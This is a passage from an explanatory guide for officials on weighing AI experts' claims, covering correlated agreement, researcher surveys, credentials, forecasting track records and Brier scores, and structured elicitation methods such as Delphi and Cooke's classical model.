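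That November, the two teams set out 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret.

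Large differences remained. Members of the *AI 2027* team then gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first making its goals match their own.

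An official can give these 11 points more weight than points agreed among allies, because each side was ready to spot the other's mistakes. But the authors are all researchers, and several of the points would give researchers better access to companies and more money for safety work. AI companies would bear more of the burden, so she should hear their objections too.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling advanced AI transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still thought people and organisations would set the pace of change, and wanted governments to focus on making society more resilient. They also took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research, although expert reviewers had rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. They set out this position when announcing their new research organisation,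 so they benefit if people think others have neglected it.

### How much a second opinion adds

If a second expert agrees with the first, an official should become more confident only if the second was less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. Call the experts X and Y. The ratio for both of them endorsing a claim is:

(chance that X endorses it if true ÷ chance that X endorses it if false) × (chance that Y then agrees if true ÷ chance that Y then agrees if false)

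Suppose that X and Y, working alone, have the same probabilities as the independent safety expert: 0.8 of endorsing a true claim and 0.3 of endorsing a false one. An official who starts at 50% should then end up with these beliefs:

| Who endorses the claim | Y's part of the formula | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | none | 2.7 | 73% |
| X and an independent Y | 0.8 ÷ 0.3 | 7.1 | 88% |
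| X and a Y who catches some of X's errors | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 | 4.0 | 80% |
| X and a Y who always follows X | 1 ÷ 1 | 2.7 | 73% |

A second expert's agreement with a first adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong. This is true whether he always agrees or does so only 40% of the time. He can study the first expert's work and still add evidence if he looks for flaws the first missed and agrees only when he finds none. Goldman thinks scientists often criticise each other enough for their agreement to count, but he also thinks that people in one field commonly share influences, so an official can't assume that they are independent.

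This can make a minority more believable than a majority. Suppose three experts say that an AI system is safe and two say that it isn't. If all five are independent and have the probabilities above, an official who first thought the system 50% likely to be safe should raise that to 61%. But if two of the three who say it is safe are following the third, she should think it 82% likely to be unsafe.

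A standard statistical formula shows how correlated errors limit the accuracy of a large group. If n people make equally reliable estimates and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. Adding another 900 would raise this only to 4.98, and it could never exceed five, however many were added. An official can rarely measure r, but she can try to lower it by consulting people with different training, employers and funders.

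In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman is wrong to treat a follower's agreement as always worthless. He thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he offers a qualified defence of counting experts. His objection is worth taking seriously partly because the table assumes the official already knows how reliable X is. In practice she may not, and she can learn about it from a well-informed follower's choice of whom to follow.

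Suppose the policymaker thinks there is a 50% chance that X is as good as the table assumes and a 50% chance that he is no better than a coin toss. His endorsement should then raise her belief in a claim from 50% to 62%. Now suppose a colleague who knows X's work well relies on him, and this makes her 90% sure that he is good. His endorsement should then raise her belief to 71% instead, although the colleague has given her new evidence only about X and not about the claim.

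Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. After a few similar choices, it can be sensible for everyone else to ignore their own evidence and copy those choices. Agreement among a very large crowd may then reflect only the first few people's information.

### Open letters

More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement asking governments and industry to deal with AI's economic and social effects, according to the commentary *We Must Act Now*. If the correlation between any two signatories' opinions were 0.2, all of them together would provide about as much evidence as five independent opinions. The correlation could be higher, because signatories endorse a text someone else wrote, often after seeing who has already signed.

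An official also doesn't know how many people refused to sign a letter or never saw it. In a field with tens of thousands of researchers, an organiser could probably find 200 willing signatories whether 5% or 60% of the field agreed. So a letter is good evidence that some serious people hold a view, but weak evidence of how common the view is. It is more informative if the signatories include people whose stakes or earlier opinions would have led her to expect the opposite view.

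### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can show how common a view is if its respondents are representative. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they invited. In one question, they asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that individual experts' estimates range from almost zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

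The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. At least half of those who answered this question gave 5% or more. Among everyone invited, that share could be as low as about 7.5% if all those who didn't reply would have given less than 5%, or at least 92.5% if they would all have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate bias in who chose to reply is still possible.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A legislator who heard only one date would get a misleading idea of what researchers expected.

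Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked attendees at a Harvard event on AI catastrophe a similar question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the question also differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

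An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had a similar problem with its choice of experts. One group came from a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, where many participants distrusted big claims about progress. Another consisted of published AI researchers in Greece. The groups replied at different rates, so the combined result depended partly on who answered.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in three rounds, and 79% of them completed all three. It looked for people who knew about identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI, and required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Such people can compare harms better than most AI researchers can. But people who think the dangers are trivial are less likely to have spent years studying them, so the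 results are a poor guide to whether experts in general are worried. Experts rated only the areas they knew, and some areas had as few as 34 raters.

These surveys show that fear of catastrophe isn't confined to a fringe of AI researchers, but they don't show a scientific consensus. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy had no proper way of forming one. He distinguishes collecting evidence, which a large international report on AI safety already did, from forming a consensus, in which scientists discuss their disagreements until they can say what they jointly believe. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to organize these discussions, though he admits that the conference depends heavily on industry funding.

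### Ranking experts by their credentials

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a ranking of scientific expertise that ordinary citizens could apply. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree or a professional qualification in a distant field. Scientists with a doctorate in another field come next, and they rank higher if they have a relevant skill, as a statistician does when judging a medical trial. Scientists with a doctorate in the field itself rank above them, followed by those who still publish in it, and then those whose work other experts often cite. The leaders who have shaped the field are at the top. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) discusses her criteria as an aid for journalists, who face much the same problem as officials.

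An official can look up most of this in an afternoon. Doing so would have helped viewers of the German debate on diesel fumes, where only one of the two professors had done research on the subject. But credentials are another form of agreement. Goldman explains that a university awards a doctorate when its own experts think a student has mastered the field's methods and its accepted facts. If those experts are wrong about the methods or facts, the student may be too. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who found strong reasons to doubt the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many formal qualifications.

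Anderson's ranking can't settle the best-known dispute about AI, which is whether it could end humanity. Hinton and Bengio think it could and LeCun doesn't, but all three belong at the top of the ranking because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The ranking also favours people who publish, so it may put a professor above a company engineer who has written no papers but knows far more about the newest models.

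A more basic difficulty is choosing which field to rank people in. Hinton is a leading expert on neural networks, but a labour economist would rank above him on how AI will affect wages. People who build AI often know best what it can do, but its effects also depend on how employers, customers and governments respond. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

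Economists, by contrast, may understand how earlier machines changed employment but not know what AI will be able to do in three years. A committee studying job losses could keep each group to its own field by asking AI researchers which tasks AI will soon be able to perform, and then asking economists how employment would change if the researchers were right.

Some questions don't belong to any group of experts. Time points out that governments needed economists, lawyers and specialists in child welfare as well as doctors during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists knew how to slow the virus but had no special knowledge of how to weigh personal freedom against the risk of death. AI researchers likewise have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept in return for faster medical progress.

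Their authority is limited even on the speed of that progress. An AI researcher may be able to tell a committee whether a model can find promising drugs. But new drugs must also pass clinical trials, which take years, so the committee should ask someone who runs trials how soon patients would get them.

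## Scoring experts by their past predictions

When credentials can't settle a dispute, an official can check how often each expert has been right. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence when they are available.

### Why old predictions are useful to a novice

A novice who can't evaluate an expert's technical claims can still check the expert's predictions once their dates have passed. In 2022, few officials could judge whether AI would soon do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. By August 2025, they could read the result in a newspaper and look up who had expected it.

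An expert whose predictions are repeatedly right probably knows something that other people don't, even if a novice can't tell what it is. Correct predictions are more convincing when a question has many possible answers. Anyone might guess correctly whether a bill will pass, but a doctor who picks the one drug in thousands that helps a patient is unlikely to have been lucky. Experts with good records can also train other people and assess their colleagues, so a few good records can help a novice judge many more experts.

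Goldman admits that a juror has no opportunity to research the witnesses. A congressional committee is in a better position because it has staff and often hears from the same people again.

### The Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is:

(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions.

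In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

| Forecast | Score, since AI reached gold standard | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (specialists) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

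The formula gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

One bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 cases. To check a forecaster's calibration, an official would need many forecasts. She could then check whether events the forecaster gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

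### How forecasts of AI have turned out

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. Karger and colleagues reported that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

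By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%.

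The specialists were only about as accurate as the superforecasters across the 38 questions, because both groups expected too much of green technology and the specialists expected even more. The specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's.

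Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, found a similar pattern when he tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

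Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 and which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several of these forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI had reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on a test of competitive programming by the same date, again well above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already running at $100 billion by July.

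Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are seven famous questions with a $1 million reward. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. Todd notes that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Given that result, a forecast of 60% by 2040 scores a respectable 0.16 (lower is better), while Todd's own forecast of 7% by December 2027 scores 0.86. Long deadlines can therefore make a forecaster who expected slow progress look accurate.

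Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of AI progress, and only slightly. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. An official who had ignored them because of their stakes would have had a worse idea of what AI could do by 2026 than one who had believed them and allowed for a delay. Todd writes a newsletter about the approach of human-level AI, so he gains from interest in the subject, but he also published his own wrong predictions. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

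Some well-known forecasts were much too optimistic about AI. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, marks this as a miss. AI learned to read many scans well, but hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton's expertise in neural networks was little help in predicting how hospitals would use them, so this miss is a stronger reason to doubt his forecasts about jobs than his forecasts of what AI can do.

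The website also records misses for Elon Musk, who said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and for Dario Amodei, who said it would soon write 90% of code. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told senators that AI wrote almost all the code at the leading companies. If he was right, Amodei seems to have been wrong only about the timing, at least for his own industry. Only one of the five forecasts that the website had settled by that month came true, but the website covers the most publicized predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

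### When experts change their forecasts

The *AI 2027* scenario described AI becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would become superintelligent between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected it to take longer. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

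In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, changed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all the authors now thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed it a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

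A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance and is waiting for a test result. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the result will raise her estimate to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 10%. Weighted by their chances, those two estimates average 20%, which matches her current estimate. If she expected the result to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. A forecaster who revises in the same direction year after year is probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

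Superforecasters on the LEAP panel may have a habit of revising their AI forecasts towards the experts' earlier ones. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast AI's importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. One such change is weak evidence of a habit, and 74% of the people who answered both times moved by no more than one point.

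The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier, which counts against the suspicion that it only adds to the alarm. Moving them later went against its interest, since a more distant danger attracts less attention. But if the new dates are about right, the ones it gave a few months earlier were poor. Admitting this is honest, but it doesn't make the new dates more reliable.

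Revising a forecast is good evidence of honesty when the expert restates the old forecast, accepts that it was wrong and says what changed. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Todd reported in August that a limit he had been 80% confident about, on AI's ability to play video games, seemed to have failed already. He explained that he had not known whether a recent burst of progress would last, so he had forecast something in between. Quietly dropping the old date, or claiming that the new one was always what the expert meant, is much weaker evidence of honesty. Unless someone records the first date, an expert can announce every year that human-level AI is two years away without ever facing a deadline.

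### Why a good record can mislead

Many claims about AI are too vague to score. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss, but companies were already using agents to write software that year, and whether that counts depends on how "join the workforce" is defined. A score can also be precise but uninformative. If LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction means a probability of 0%, he will get a perfect score every year that extinction doesn't happen.

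Even clear questions can take years to settle. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that of the 111 questions about AI progress Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An expert's score on a short record also depends a lot on luck. Suppose one expert gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 60%. Over ten unrelated questions, the worse expert has a 40% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. Over 100 questions, the chance is still about 8%.

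Selection also makes lucky experts look skilled. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get all ten right, and that person would be the most likely to appear on television. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make a breakthrough in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one success can't show how much he knew. The answers to different questions about AI also tend to be correlated. Someone who always expected rapid progress would have been right on nearly all of them since 2022, but that record would reflect one correct assumption rather than dozens of separate judgments.

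Accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Among participants in its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100, so track records did not clearly favour either the worried or the unworried. This finding is tentative because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, which is too few to reliably separate skill from luck. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030.

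Experts who predict technology well may not predict politics well. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, and was close on the cost and size of training runs. But he also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened as he predicted. Nardo thinks that politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that extrapolating trends can't predict politics.

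Officials mostly need a different kind of advice, about what would happen if they passed a law. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how far this skill extends to questions about what would follow from some other event. Such forecasts are hard to score. Congress will either pass a licensing bill or reject it, so nobody can observe what happens both with and without licences.

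### When experts follow the best records

Track records can cause trouble even when they are public and accurate. The philosopher Alice Huang showed this in *Track Records* with a computer model of scientists trying to learn how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs and predicts the next toss. Some reason more accurately than others. Each scientist can see the average Brier score of everyone else's predictions.

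In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also move their beliefs towards the average view of the colleagues with the best records. This makes the scientists less accurate, and the most trusted among them are less likely to be the ones with the most accurate beliefs.

Luck decides who has the best record after the first few tosses. The other scientists copy these early leaders, including their mistakes, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. After that, longer records don't help much, because two scientists who put the chance of heads at 70% and 72% will have nearly the same record. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait for 50 tosses before consulting each other, and a little when half of them chose colleagues at random.

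The model describes scientists who learn from each other, whereas an official who follows the forecaster with the best record does not make that forecaster less accurate. Huang also mentions a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to trust, and the most reliable come to lead. But AI forecasters do read each other, and many will have noticed when the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. A committee could ask each forecaster what she thought before she saw the others' predicted dates. It should also keep hearing from some forecasters whose early predictions were inaccurate.

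### Signs of honesty and dishonesty

An expert with an excellent record can still mislead a committee on the day it matters. Guerrero therefore wants novices to have a second kind of record, of how honestly the expert has behaved. Some of his warning signs, such as faked data, are plain enough, but others are harder to interpret:

| Warning sign | Example in AI | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
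| Refusing to disclose data or methods | A company publishes a safety score but not the test | Developers could train their models on the published questions |
| Avoiding review by other experts | A safety group releases its findings only on its own website | Journals take too long |
| Claiming expertise in another field | A neural network researcher forecasts unemployment | She is relying on economists' work |
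| Selling opinions that contradict earlier ones | A consultant reverses his view after gaining a client | New evidence changed his mind |

Guerrero also lists quoting people out of context and lending one's name to dishonest organisations. He doubts that most novices could compile such a record from the internet, where information about experts is patchy and often comes from experts trying to look good. A legislator's staff can do better, because they can keep transcripts and ask the expert to explain.

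### A file on a frequent adviser

A useful file could fit on one page. Staff would write down each prediction in the expert's own words, with its date, its deadline and a probability if the expert gave one. A file on Kokotajlo might begin like this:

| Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI assistants will be everywhere in 2026 | Right |
| 2021 | AI propaganda will surge | Mostly wrong, as he has said himself |
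| 2025, with colleagues | The largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Too low: Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| 2025, with colleagues | China will centralise its AI companies' work by mid-2026 | Wrong |
| 2026 | 50% chance that AI companies automate all their research by the end of 2028 | Open |

Below the table, staff could note his stakes, any of Guerrero's warning signs and how he has dealt with his mistakes. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo could have reported that progress was at 75% or 84% of their predicted pace by averaging individual predictions instead of groups of related ones. They thought that method was worse and used the less flattering 65%. That choice belongs in the file as a small sign of honesty.

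Staff need to keep the same kind of file on every frequent adviser, or they will collect the mistakes of people they already distrust. They should also let each expert correct the entries. Most statements at hearings won't be precise enough to include, so a member could ask the witness to make a prediction that can be checked within two years and to say how likely it is to come true.

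## Structured expert elicitation

Officials often need a numerical estimate, such as of how much a new AI model would help criminals, and want several experts' views before settling on one. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* warns that when experts meet as a committee to reach agreement, one person, or a coalition with vested interests, commonly dominates. It adds that members are often unwilling to retract an opinion they have stated in public, even after others have proved it false.

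Structured expert elicitation replaces the open meeting with a fixed procedure for drawing quantitative judgements from several experts and combining them. Governments and researchers have used it to estimate how fast ice sheets will melt, how dangerous a volcano is and how many people fall ill from contaminated food. The main procedures differ in whether the experts talk to each other, whether they have to agree, and whether everyone's answer counts equally.

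### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. A facilitator sends every panellist the same questions, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and asks whether anyone wants to change their answers. After two or three rounds, the facilitator reports the typical answer and how much the panel still disagrees.

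Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new AI model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. They answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. In a meeting, the others might defer to the woman who said 60% or ignore her, depending on whether she is famous. In a Delphi study, they see her estimate and her reason, that hospitals rarely update their software, but not her name. They can then raise their estimates, or she can lower hers, without seeming to lose an argument.

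Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments on the Delphi technique. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than the average of people who never interacted. They did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that the laboratory versions differed from real Delphi panels, for example in how much the panellists knew, so these results are only a rough guide to how a panel of AI specialists would perform.

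Delphi also gives the facilitator a good deal of power. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) points out that the facilitator's framing affects how the panel hears each view. Summarizing the argument about hospital software as "one outlier" would probably change fewer minds than quoting it in full.

### SHELF and IDEA

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, a facilitator asks the experts to agree on a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible answer is. Each expert first writes down her judgements in private, for instance that the true figure is as likely to be above 40 as below it. The facilitator turns these judgements into curves, and the experts explain why their curves differ. The group then chooses the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing the discussion.

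An expert can accept that curve without giving up her own opinion, which makes agreement easier. But she has to argue for it in front of her colleagues, so a senior or forceful one can still sway the result.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works:

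1. Investigate: each expert studies the background material, makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: the group goes through the estimates, concentrating on disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion in the IDEA protocol is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). That study used the protocol to estimate how much an AI model would help a criminal group develop and use malware.

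IDEA is also designed to reduce overconfidence. Experts give four figures for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when simply asked for a 90% range, so experts using IDEA choose the range themselves and then say how sure of it they are.

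### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. The experts answer the questions that officials care about, along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

For each question, an expert gives three figures, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the top one.

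Suppose a careful expert and an overconfident one each answer ten seed questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Careful expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% figure | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% figures | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% figures | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% figure | 5% | 1 | 3 |

The overconfident expert was 90% sure of each of his ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. Cooke's calibration score measures how bad this is:

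calibration = the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × the sum of s ln(s/p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have fallen there, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum covers all four intervals and is zero if the shares match in each one. The chi-square distribution describes how large the mismatch tends to be through luck alone. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

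For the careful expert the sum is 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so she scores 0.83. For the overconfident expert the sum is 0.75, the product is 15.0, and the score is 0.002.

Calibration alone would be a poor guide because it does little to punish vagueness. An expert who gave such enormous ranges that all ten true values fell in the two middle intervals, five in each, would still score 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ranges:

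information = the average, over all seed questions, of the sum of p ln(p/r)

To find r, the organisers first take the smallest range that includes the true value and every expert's figures for a question, and extend it by 10% at each end. For each of an expert's four intervals, r is the share of this overall range that the interval covers. If the overall range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 has an information score of 0.23, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

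An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. They then scale the weights to add up to one and use them to average the experts' distributions.

Even if the overconfident expert is twice as informative because his ranges are narrower, the careful expert gets about 230 times his weight. A cut-off of, say, 0.01 would exclude the overconfident expert completely. Differences this large are normal. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

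### Whether weighting beats a plain average

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches using studies that organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had commissioned between 2006 and 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions.

Cooke's weights gave better results than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, so it favoured Cooke's method. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to earlier tests by Cooke, and adds that those tests measured success with the score that the weights are designed to raise.

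Colson and Cooke answered the first part of the objection with cross-validation. They set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, tested the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000. The combined score was typically 1.44 times as high with Cooke's weights.

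That advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands within a single panel. But an official who most wants to avoid false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. The test of calibration was also weak, because a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test.

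The second part of the objection still applies, because Colson and Cooke again used Cooke's own score. Cooke also has a stake in the success of his method. The best reply comes from an earlier test by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe. Eggstaff's team divided up the seed questions of 62 studies in different ways to generate 75 million predictions, then compared which panel's middle figure was closer to the truth. Cooke's weights gave the closer figure 74% of the time. This result is less certain than the number of predictions suggests, since they all came from the same 62 studies.

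Some other tests found weaker evidence for Cooke's weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, found that they did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found an advantage across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40. These tests left out one seed question at a time and predicted its answer from the rest. Cooke argues that this is unfair to his method, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight in the panel that has to predict the answer.

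Equal weights are also easy to explain, and nobody can influence them by choosing convenient seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that performance-based weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. In a study from San Diego, Cooke's weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions Colson and Cooke used to set them.

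The case against weighting experts equally is that most of them judge their own uncertainty poorly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. A panel can calculate both the equal-weighted and performance-weighted averages with little extra work, and an official should worry if they differ a lot.

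### What the procedures do about stakes

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, or for an employee to give a figure her employer would dislike. For this reason, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) had experts give their estimates to the facilitator in confidence. Asking for written reasons also helps, because the rest of the panel can see when an estimate is unsupported.

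Scoring detects overconfidence, whether it comes from hope or fear, and can also detect some biases. An engineer who always expects her own field to advance quickly will tend to get seed questions about that field wrong, so her judgments will count for less. This works even if she is unaware of the bias and nobody accuses her of it.

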